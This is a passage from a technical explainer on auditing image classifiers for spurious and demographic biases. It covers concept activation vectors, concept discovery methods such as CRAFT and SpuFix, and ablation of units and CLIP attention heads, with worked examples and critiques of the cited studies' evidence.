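With the artificial birds, the networks had to rely on the part that defined each class, so that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. Filter CAVs did so in only one, a ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues measured only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1. The test therefore shows that pattern CAVs detect an influence more reliably, but not that they always get its sign right.

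A filter is better for deciding whether an image or a layer contains a concept. A pattern is better for testing how a prediction responds to the concept and for correcting a model, where a wrong vector would suppress something other than the concept. But a pattern includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, relevant or not, so it needs a balanced probe dataset.

Patterns are also quick to compute. FastCAV, a recent method designed for speed, subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues' paper on the different types of CAV shows that the result is the pattern multiplied by the share of non-concept examples, so it has the same direction. It also shows that when the two groups are the same size, the filter from ridge regression, which penalises large weights, approaches the pattern as the penalty grows. This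 may partly explain why Wenkmann and Garreau found the vectors from different methods to be very similar, while Pahde and colleagues found large differences. An auditor can't know in advance whether the filter and the pattern will be similar, but can quickly compute and compare them.

### Checks for a gender or race CAV

- Photograph or select the groups in the same settings, with similar clothing, framing and light. Compute the difference between groups within each setting, then average the differences.
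- Compare women with men, or one racial group with each of the others, instead of with random images.
- Use the difference of means for TCAV. Compute a classifier's weights as well, and investigate if the two vectors give scores on opposite sides of 0.5.
- Measure accuracy on new images, preferably from another source, and repeat the test with a second probe dataset.
- Compute the cosine similarity with CAVs for likely companions of the attribute, such as kitchens, long hair, make-up or red clothing.
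- In convolutional layers, map the spatial norms and flip the probe images at random.
- Test several layers and report all the results, alongside scores for random vectors.
- Report the spread between runs and the average derivative as well as the TCAV score.

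## Finding a bias that nobody has named

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from its list, and a CAV can only be built for an attribute that somebody has collected examples of. An auditor who suspects a gender bias can test for it, but will miss a bias towards dark backgrounds unless somebody thinks of backgrounds first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that people could test an unlimited number of concepts and may choose the wrong ones. Free-text labels can describe concepts that aren't on a fixed list, but someone still has to notice which of several thousand labelled units matters.

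In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images of one age group. When they tested for these signals, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for a network that relied on the tag did not differ significantly from those for a normal network.

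They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, people who saw TCAV scores gave a median answer of 2 if the researchers had warned them about possible signals and 3 if they had not. People who saw only the predictions gave a median answer of 4 with or without the warning. The TCAV users who had been warned were the only group to reject the faulty model.

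### Splitting a layer into concepts

One way around this is to derive the concepts from the activations. Ghorbani and colleagues cut the images of a class into segments, grouped segments with similar activations, and computed a TCAV score for each group. For the class "basketball" in Inception-V3, the most important group showed players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they checked, 48 contained a jersey.

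Grouping puts each segment in a single group, even if it shows both a wing and water. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead use non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each piece of an image as a sum of concepts. They put the activations in a table A, with one row per image patch and one column per unit, and look for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce it:

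A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, represented as a vector over the units, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. Suppose "wing" is (1, 0, 1) and "water" is (0, 2, 1). A patch with activations (1, 4, 3) then contains one part wing and two parts water.

Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to each other. A CAV may give a unit a negative weight just to cancel out brightness, as in the earlier example of lakes and forests, but a concept in W cannot. This restriction tends to make the concepts easier to recognise. The method needs a layer without negative activations, such as one that follows a ReLU.

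Fel and colleagues choose the images by the class the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is right. If they used only correct predictions, they could miss the cues behind the mistakes.

The factorisation can lose information that the network uses, because it is fitted only to reproduce the activations. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with the version rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts. For the class "train", the network then classified only 40% of the images correctly. The method introduced in the paper adds a penalty for changing the predictions, and it kept accuracy at 100%. An auditor can run the same check on any set of concepts before relying on it.

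### Scoring concepts by the mistakes they would correct

A list of concepts doesn't show which ones are spurious. Vitry and colleagues rank them using the network's mistakes. They need a held-out set of images with class labels, but no labels for backgrounds, gender or any other attribute. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Take the images that the network assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and factorise the patches' activations into concepts.
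2. Collect the false negatives (members of the class that the network missed) and the false positives (other images that it wrongly assigned to the class).
3. For each mistake, record which concepts are active, meaning that their amount is above zero.
4. Change the activations by one step in the direction that reduces the error: a′ = a − d∇L(a). Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and d is the size of the step. Set any negative results to zero. The network's weights stay the same.
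5. Record which concepts are active in a′.

The bias score of a concept is

S = ½ [(FN after − FN before) + (FP before − FP after)]

where "FN before" is the share of false negatives in which the concept is active before the step, and so on. The score is high if correcting the mistakes usually means adding the concept to false negatives and removing it from false positives.

The toy bird classifier, whose waterbird score is A + 2B − 2C, shows why this could work. It made two mistakes. Suppose the step moves the activations by (1, 2, −2) to raise the score, or by the opposite amount to lower it:

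| Mistake | (A, B, C) before | (A, B, C) after | Bird's body (A) | Water (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck in a forest (false negative) | (3, 0, 2) | (4, 2, 0) | active before and after | added |
| Sparrow by a lake (false positive) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | absent before and after | removed |

Water scores ½(1 + 1) = 1 and the body scores 0. The missed duck already has webbed feet and a long bill, so the step can't switch on the body concept and can only add the missing background.

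This reasoning assumes that most mistakes come from a spurious cue. If the network missed ducks because reeds hid their bills, the step would add the body concept, and a legitimate concept would get a high score.

Vitry and colleagues use a step size of d = 20,000 because they found that larger steps made the scores more reliable, up to a point. With two classes and a linear prediction layer, the gradient lies along the same line for every image, so after a very large step the activations depend mostly on the prediction layer's weights. The score probably compares the concepts those weights favour with the concepts in the misclassified images.

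### Results on birds and faces

Vitry and colleagues extracted ten concepts per class and treated those scoring above 0.55 as biased, a cut-off they chose using datasets with known biases. On Waterbirds, the image patches that best matched these concepts were, on average, more than 80% background. An image-labelling program labelled typical patches "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" or "sea" for waterbirds.

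The researchers then measured how strongly the presence of each concept correlated with the known spurious attribute, using a coefficient for yes-or-no variables. On Waterbirds, the average correlation was 0.389 for the concepts flagged as biased and 0.154 for other pairs of concepts and attributes. On CelebA, where the attribute is gender, the averages were 0.163 and 0.124. Both differences were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.163 accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

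To see whether the flagged concepts affected predictions, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each image's activations and scaled the result back to its original length. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| | Waterbirds, overall accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
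| Flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% (± 8.5) | 94.1% | 45.4% (± 17.9) |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without retraining. The Waterbirds gain is convincing because random removal did not help the worst group. The CelebA gain is less convincing because the resulting accuracy, 53.8%, is well within the wide range of results from random removal. Worst-group accuracy on both datasets also remains far below what methods with group labels achieve. Vitry and colleagues cite 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for retraining the last layer, though the Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network.

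A third test used handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious attribute. Removing the flagged concepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the audit. Removing concepts at random reduced it even more. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network's concepts mixed colour with the shape of the digit, so removing one impaired the other.

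They also trained networks on digits whose colours were unrelated to the label. These networks had no colour bias, yet on average one or two of their concepts scored above 0.55. Removing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of audit images and to 75.5% with another. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a stricter cut-off would have avoided the false alarms, but it could miss weaker biases in other networks.

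### Why removing concepts can help when they barely match gender

Vitry and colleagues' explanation is that gender is spread across the whole face, while their concepts come from small patches. The flagged concepts on CelebA included long hair, lips, eye make-up and hairlines. Each is weakly related to gender, so removing several could improve the classifier's results on blond men even though none matches gender closely.

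The network may also have no single cue for gender. If it has learned that long hair suggests "blond", it will tend to miss blond men because most of them have short hair. Its mistakes then affect men because it relies on long hair. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, found evidence of a similar cue using a different method. They trained a second network to sort images of the same class into two groups so that the first network's confidence in the right answer differed as much as possible between them. For a gender classifier, the groups differed in how much hair was visible. This method identifies the images on which a network does badly, but not the component responsible.

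A less favourable explanation is that some flagged concepts are legitimate. One that counted as a bias towards "not blond" showed only dark hair, which the classifier should use. Removing it could make the network predict "blond" more often, which would raise accuracy on blond men whatever their hair length. The other results are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 81.3% to 86.4% while overall accuracy fell slightly. To check, an auditor could lower the original network's cut-off for "blond" until it predicted "blond" as often as the edited network, then compare the two networks' accuracy on blond men.

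These explanations can all be partly true, but the correlation is too weak to call any of these concepts "the gender direction". One of the less common concepts, dark or coloured backgrounds, had a correlation of 0.318 with being male. Few auditors looking for gender bias would have thought to collect examples of backgrounds.

### Searching ImageNet by eye

Another approach is to show people candidate features and have them judge which are spurious. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022). They looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which are enough to make a network predict a class even when the object is absent.

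They start from the last hidden layer and multiply each unit's activation by its weight for class k. The resulting list, ψ(x), shows how much each unit contributes to the class score for image x. They then apply principal component analysis to the lists for all training images of the class. This finds directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to each other, along which the contributions vary most. Each direction adds the following amount to the class score:

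αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

where ψ̄ is the average list for the class. Take a layer with two units and an image whose contributions exceed the average by (3, 4). For v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the amount is 1.4 × 5 = 7. For v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.2 × 0 = 0. Together they make 7, which is exactly how far the image's class score exceeds the average. The whole score can therefore be divided among the directions.

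For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, a program starts from a plain grey image and alters it to make α as large as possible. The researchers kept the ten directions whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. Generating these images requires an adversarially robust network, meaning one trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network they would look like noise.

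A machine-learning researcher then examined each direction's generated image, the five training images with the highest α, and heat maps of the regions responsible. A direction counted as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and produced 337 candidates. After a second person checked them, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

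One of the features for "hummingbird" was a bird feeder, which was visible in about 15% of the training images. The network labelled photographs of feeders as "hummingbird" even when there were no birds, including when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was one of the available classes. Graffiti triggered "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala". Three ordinary networks made the same mistakes on selected photographs, so the cause is probably the training data rather than the robust network.

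Neuhaus and colleagues compared their directions with single units, which Singla and Feizi had used in an earlier search. The five most important units for "hummingbird" responded to very similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder. Because principal components are at right angles to each other, they tend to pick out more varied groups of images.

### Removing the features without retraining

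The correction, called SpuFix, follows from dividing up the score. For each spurious direction, it subtracts α from the class score when α is positive and does nothing when α is negative:

corrected score = original score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

If a feeder adds 7 to the score for "hummingbird", SpuFix subtracts the 7. To apply SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's last hidden layer along which activations vary most closely with α across the training images.

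The test of SpuFix used 100 of the features, with 75 photographs of each that showed the feature without the class object. The AUC here is the chance that a real member of the class gets a higher probability for that class than one of these photographs. SpuFix raised the robust network's average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. For "bookshop", where the spurious feature was a shop front, the AUC rose from 0.332 to 0.932.

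The photographs make the problem look more common than it is, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of four networks had misclassified. So they also collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, US flags and canalside buildings, without using any network to select them. The robust network misclassified 21 of these 30 as "hummingbird", "flagpole" or "gondola", but only seven with SpuFix.

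Gains were smaller on other networks, often around 0.01 or less, with almost no loss of accuracy. VOLO-D5 had one of the larger gains, from 0.882 to 0.907. A high AUC doesn't rule out a serious problem. One large network had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still assigned that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting and no quill. For "puck", Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that networks never learned the object, because it is tiny or invisible in many training images. Removing the hockey players as a cue can't teach the networks to recognize a puck.

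### What the two searches require

| | Vitry and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | For the audit images | For the training images |
| Misclassified examples | Essential | Not needed |
| Human judgement | To interpret the flagged concepts | To examine ten directions per class |
| Network | Any with a suitable non-negative layer | An adversarially robust one for the search |

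The first method is seriously limited because it depends on the network making mistakes. If the audit images contain the same correlation as the training data, few of them will show a duck in a forest or a sparrow by a lake. Vitry and colleagues suggest adding deliberately difficult images when a network makes few errors. The search by Neuhaus and colleagues can find the bird feeder even if the network classifies every hummingbird correctly.

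However, their rule that the heat map must fall mostly outside the class object makes the search unsuitable for many social biases. In a face classifier, signs of gender or age are on the face itself, so a labeller following the rule would reject them. The first method can flag such features, as it did with lips and make-up, but somebody then has to decide whether each feature is legitimate evidence.

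Other methods find candidates by clustering heat maps (SpRAy) or by learning a much larger set of concepts (sparse autoencoders). *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the network's output probabilities. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the language model revises the description to raise the probability of a chosen class. This suits commercial systems whose internals are secret, but it produces a text description rather than a component that an auditor could remove.

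People still have to name the bias with any of these methods, but they can do so after seeing the candidates. Once someone recognises a bird feeder, the auditor can collect new photographs of feeders, with and without hummingbirds, and test for that attribute directly.

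## Testing by ablation whether a component causes the bias

Network Dissection, concept activation vectors and concept searches all identify components that track an attribute. To test whether the network uses one of these components, an auditor can ablate it, replacing its output with a value that doesn't depend on the input while leaving the other components as they are, and compare the predictions before and after. The test is easy to run, but its result depends on the replacement value, the comparison, and the images and groups used.

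### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0 for every input. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a reference set of inputs. The two can give different answers even in the toy bird classifier, which computes A + 2B − 2C and answers "waterbird" when the score is above 1. The water unit B has an average of 1 over the four images:

| Image | Original score | B set to 0 | B set to its mean |
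|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Duck in a forest | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sparrow in a forest | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Sparrow by a lake | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Zero ablation corrects the classification of the sparrow by the lake, while mean ablation corrects nothing. Yet the last two columns differ by exactly 2 in every row, so both methods remove the same information about water. Setting B to 0 also lowers the average score by 2, which corrects the sparrow's classification just as a stricter cut-off for "waterbird" would. The scores are better evidence here than the answers, since they show that the gap between a duck on a lake and a duck in a forest shrinks from 8 to 4 with either method.

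Zero ablation assumes that 0 is neutral, meaning roughly "nothing detected". This is often reasonable for a unit that follows a ReLU, because such units output 0 for many inputs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. Mean ablation assumes that the average is an ordinary value, but B is always 0 or 2, so its average of 1 never occurs. The average also depends on the reference set. If most of the photographs show men, a mean-ablated gender component will signal "mostly male" for every image.

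Researchers who study transformers often prefer mean ablation to zeroing a component's output. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore give later ones an unfamiliar input.

Ablation deletes information that the network needs, and it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, their method did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Both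 standard methods therefore greatly overstated how much the model needed the typical component.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in other cases. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports no difference between the two when removing biased components from CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Running both takes little compute, and a result that appears with only one of them needs an explanation.

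Coding errors can also make ablation results misleading, particularly for attention heads. An attention head gathers information from other parts of the input, such as other patches of an image. Each transformer layer has several heads and mixes their outputs before passing them on. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that one natural way of coding the ablation zeroes part of the output after this mixing, so it removes a little of every head. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the faulty code and the correct code had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two versions had no heads in common among their five most important.

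### What to compare the result with

As a control, the auditor should also ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. These should come from the same layers, because depth affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones.

One random set is not enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 attention heads in a model that answers questions about images. They forced the heads to attend to one region and measured how far the answer followed. Single random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so an auditor who drew only one could have reached almost any conclusion. They recommend ranking the candidate set among many random ones:

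p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

R is the number of random sets, and b is the number that score at least as high as the candidate. The smallest possible p is 1/11 (about 0.09) with 10 random sets and 1/251 (about 0.004) with 250.

In this test, none of the 12 sets of heads chosen for attending to relevant regions steered answers significantly better than random sets. When Kadir and Sonntag cut off the heads' access to the image, doing so for two of the 12 sets caused far more damage than for any of 250 random sets. A model can therefore depend on a set of heads that steers its answers no better than other sets.

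The auditor should also choose components on one set of data and test them on another. Otherwise, the components with the largest effects will include some that ranked high only by chance. Huang ranked GPT-2's 144 heads on half the examples and tested the top five on the other half, where their effect was well above that of each of the 1,000 random sets. In *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods that study network internals, the researchers also chose the comparison heads without looking at ablation results.

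A component can pass all these checks because the model relies on it for many tasks. Huang's five heads were chosen for a copying task, but ablating them also affected arithmetic, and the two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found the same problem in five language models. Ablating the attention heads and larger blocks identified for one task reduced accuracy on that task about as much as ablating those identified for another task. In a bias audit, the equivalent check is whether ablating a "gender" component also changes how the model treats age.

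Finally, the auditor needs results for each group as well as overall accuracy. Overall accuracy shows whether the ablation has broken the network, which matters because a network that guesses at random treats all groups equally and could appear unbiased. An early dispute about single units centered on the need for separate results.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

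selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. They then ablated units and measured the effect on the network's overall loss.

Selectivity hardly predicted importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks trained on small photographs. In the photograph networks, more selective units therefore tended to matter less, although nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through highly selective units may be misleading. They warned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not apply to units that respond to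 features such as water.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10% for at least one class when ablated.

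The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict the largest drop in accuracy on any one class. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 percentage points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

Accuracy on the worst-affected of the 365 classes will usually drop by chance alone. Chance can't plausibly explain the 50% drop for waterfalls after a waterfall unit was removed, but it could inflate smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way cut accuracy on the class by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. However, they seem to have chosen the units and measured the drop on the same images, which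 favours the chosen units over the random ones.

### Removing twenty units from a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage from ablating them on held-out images. They used zero ablation on the 512-unit last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they tested how accurately the network could tell that class from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

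| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. On average across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

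According to Network Dissection, the four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels helped explain the ablation results, but the ablation doesn't show whether the network should rely on these things. Trees are common at ski resorts but don't define them, so a tree unit could carry a spurious correlation. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the unit and compare the effect on images of ski resorts with and without trees.

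### Labelling CLIP's attention heads with TextSpan

The most direct attempt to locate a social bias in an image model this way concerns CLIP, which turns each image and each piece of text into a vector. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class name whose vector is most similar to the image's. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image vector into a sum of contributions from CLIP's components, including each attention head. Each contribution can be compared directly with text.

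Their algorithm, TextSpan, labels a head in four steps:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images, and the text vectors for about 3,500 descriptions.
2. Multiply each description's vector by each contribution, entry by entry, and add up the products. Choose the description whose totals vary most between images.
3. Subtract the part that lies along the chosen description from all the contributions and from the other descriptions.
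4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the candidate descriptions are "woman" (1, 0), "dress" (0.8, 0.6) and "outdoors" (0, 1). The dot products of the contributions with each description have variances of 9, 6.1 and 1, respectively. TextSpan chooses "woman" first because it has the highest variance, then subtracts the "woman" direction from the contributions and the other descriptions. This leaves "dress" as (0, 0.6) with a variance of only 0.36, so TextSpan chooses "outdoors" second. The subtraction stops TextSpan from listing several descriptions of the same thing.

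Some heads specialise in colours, shapes or places. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the heads whose labels concerned location and tested CLIP on Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious attribute. In the middle-sized of three models, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads instead gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Reporting only the best attempt favours the random heads, which makes the result more convincing. In the smallest model, though, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% without the location heads and to 52.3% with the best random choice, so more than half of the gain may have had little to do with location.

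### Searching for gender and age heads

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to look for gender and age bias. Their version of CLIP has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. They tested it on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from FACET, a dataset for measuring fairness. The model identified the right occupation in 64.3% of the photographs. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors "nurse", compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

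Instead of making concept activation vectors from example images, Yasser and colleagues averaged CLIP's text vectors for five phrases per concept, such as "woman" and "she" for "female". They used these vectors to select heads:

1. For each head and occupation, average the head's contributions over all images of that occupation.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the vectors for the occupation and for each demographic group.
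3. Keep the head if its strongest similarity to a group exceeds its second strongest by more than one threshold, and its similarity to the occupation exceeds another. Both comparisons ignore minus signs.

A head became a candidate if it passed for at least one occupation. To set the thresholds, they tried 40 values of the first and 60 of the second. For each of the 2,400 combinations, they mean-ablated all the candidates and measured bias and accuracy. They kept the combination with the least bias among those that didn't reduce accuracy.

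They also ran TextSpan on each head, after adding the 42 occupations and six demographic groups to its list of descriptions. If a demographic description ranked among a head's top 20, they took this as further evidence that the head encoded the attribute.

To measure bias, they used Cramér's V, which shows how strongly two sets of categories are related. For one true occupation, the auditor makes a table with a row for each gender and a column for each predicted occupation, then computes

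χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1)) )

O is the number of people in a cell, and E is the number expected if predictions were unrelated to gender (the row total times the column total, divided by N). N is the number of people, G the number of genders and K the number of predicted occupations. V ranges from 0, when the predictions have the same distribution for each gender, to 1.

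Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 female doctors "doctor" and 80 "nurse", and labels 60 of 100 male doctors "doctor" and 40 "nurse". The expected counts for each gender are 40 "doctor" and 60 "nurse", and every actual count is off by 20. So χ² = 2 × 400/40 + 2 × 400/60 = 33.3, and V = √(33.3 / 200) = 0.41. If the model instead labelled 80% of both groups "nurse", V would be 0 even though most of its answers were wrong, so V has to be read together with accuracy.

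### What happened to the doctors and nurses

The search selected four heads for gender, all in the last three layers. Ablating them lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. For comparison, Yasser and colleagues ablated ten random sets of four heads from the same layers. These ablations left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

The overall V is hard to interpret. It can't be the average for the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, because the fifth-highest V among occupations is 0.255, so that average can be at most 0.28. Perhaps it comes from a single table of all occupations. In that case, even a perfect classifier would score above 0 if the men and women in the photographs had different jobs.

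The results for doctors are clearer because everyone in the table has the same occupation. Most of the change came from one head in the last layer, called L23H4:

| Heads ablated | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 0.399 |
| L23H4 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 0.237 |
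| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.212 |

Ablating L23H4 raised the number of female doctors correctly identified from 24 to 47 of 179, while the results for men hardly changed. L23H4 also accounted for about 90% of the reduction in V for craftsmen, a class in which the model had often mistaken women for sellers.

Ablating all four heads lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points. This loss accompanies the gain for doctors because the signal that pushes the model towards "nurse" for women also helps it recognise female nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, accuracy rose for 11, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than correct it, partly because it can shift bias from one group to another.

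The same method largely failed for age. Ablating the three selected heads lowered V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age gap was among guards, whom the model recognised 89.3% of the time if they were young and 44.8% if they were older. Ablation left the figure for older guards unchanged and slightly increased V for guards.

### How far the random heads answer the selection problem

Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the lowest V, then reported V on the same photographs. The random sets of heads did not have this advantage because each was tried only once. The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity but argue that the search chose thresholds rather than heads. This defence is weak because the thresholds determine the heads, although searching over thresholds does limit which sets could be chosen.

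The random control is a better defence. If random sets vary with a standard deviation of 0.002 and follow a normal distribution, the best of 2,400 independent sets would typically lower V by about 0.007, whereas the four heads lowered it by 0.019. Many threshold combinations probably selected the same heads, so the search tested fewer than 2,400 distinct sets. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

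However, this calculation assumes that no single head has an unusually large effect, and L23H4 does. A random set has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any particular head from the last layer, so there is about a 52% chance that ten sets would all miss L23H4. They could just as easily have missed another head with a large effect. Ten sets also can't give a p-value below 0.09 under the ranking formula.

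The control thus shows that the chosen heads matter more than typical heads in the same layers, but it doesn't show that the search found them because of the text vectors. A search that rewards low V would tend to pick a head like L23H4 whenever the thresholds allowed it, even if the vectors represented gender poorly.

Three further tests would help:

- Choose the thresholds on half of the photographs and measure V on the other half. Yeo and colleagues did something similar in their own study of CLIP, choosing heads with 25 occupations and testing them on 152 others.
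- Give the random heads the same search. The auditor could shuffle the similarity scores among the heads in each layer, try all 2,400 combinations, record the lowest V, and repeat this many times.
- Ablate each of the 64 heads in the last four layers separately, to see whether the heads that the vectors rank highest also have the largest effects.

Yasser and colleagues also cite the TextSpan labels and the changes within occupations. TextSpan gave L23H4 labels such as "A photo of a woman" without using ablation results, but it relies on the same text vectors as the selection method. Both could therefore make the same mistake, such as taking a head that responds to nurses' uniforms for a gender head. The results for doctors aren't independent evidence either, because they come from the photographs used in the search.

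The search for age heads also selected L23H4, and ablating the three age heads lowered V for gender by 0.015, far more than it lowered V for age. L23H4 therefore probably affects how this model labels female doctors, but is not specific to gender. With all four heads ablated, the model still labelled women doctors "nurse" 18.6 percentage points more often than men, down from 38.8, so a substantial part of the bias lies elsewhere.

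### Why a null result doesn't clear a component

The failure to find age heads through ablation doesn't establish that the tested heads play no part in age bias, because other components may do the same job, like the many "airplane" units in ResNet. Suppose two units both output 2 for a lake, and the next layer uses whichever output is larger. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the signal. An auditor who tested the units only individually would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

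Later components can also compensate for an ablated component, which researchers call self-repair. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) mean-ablated all the units in one layer of a smaller CLIP model and let the later layers adjust. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 29.6% when they removed only what those units contributed to the output through later attention heads, without letting anything adjust. They attribute the difference to self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the last-layer units that compensated most were usually ones that had been counteracting the ablated head's answer.

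The study of gender and age heads avoids self-repair because it edits each head's contribution to the final image vector, after all the layers have run. For the same reason, it misses any influence a head has through later layers. A head in layer 10 could detect age and pass that information to many later heads without contributing much to the image vector directly.

The measurements may also be too coarse. Only 29 of the guards were older people, so each one counts for 3.4 percentage points. As the toy classifier showed, an ablation can also halve the influence of the background without changing any answers.

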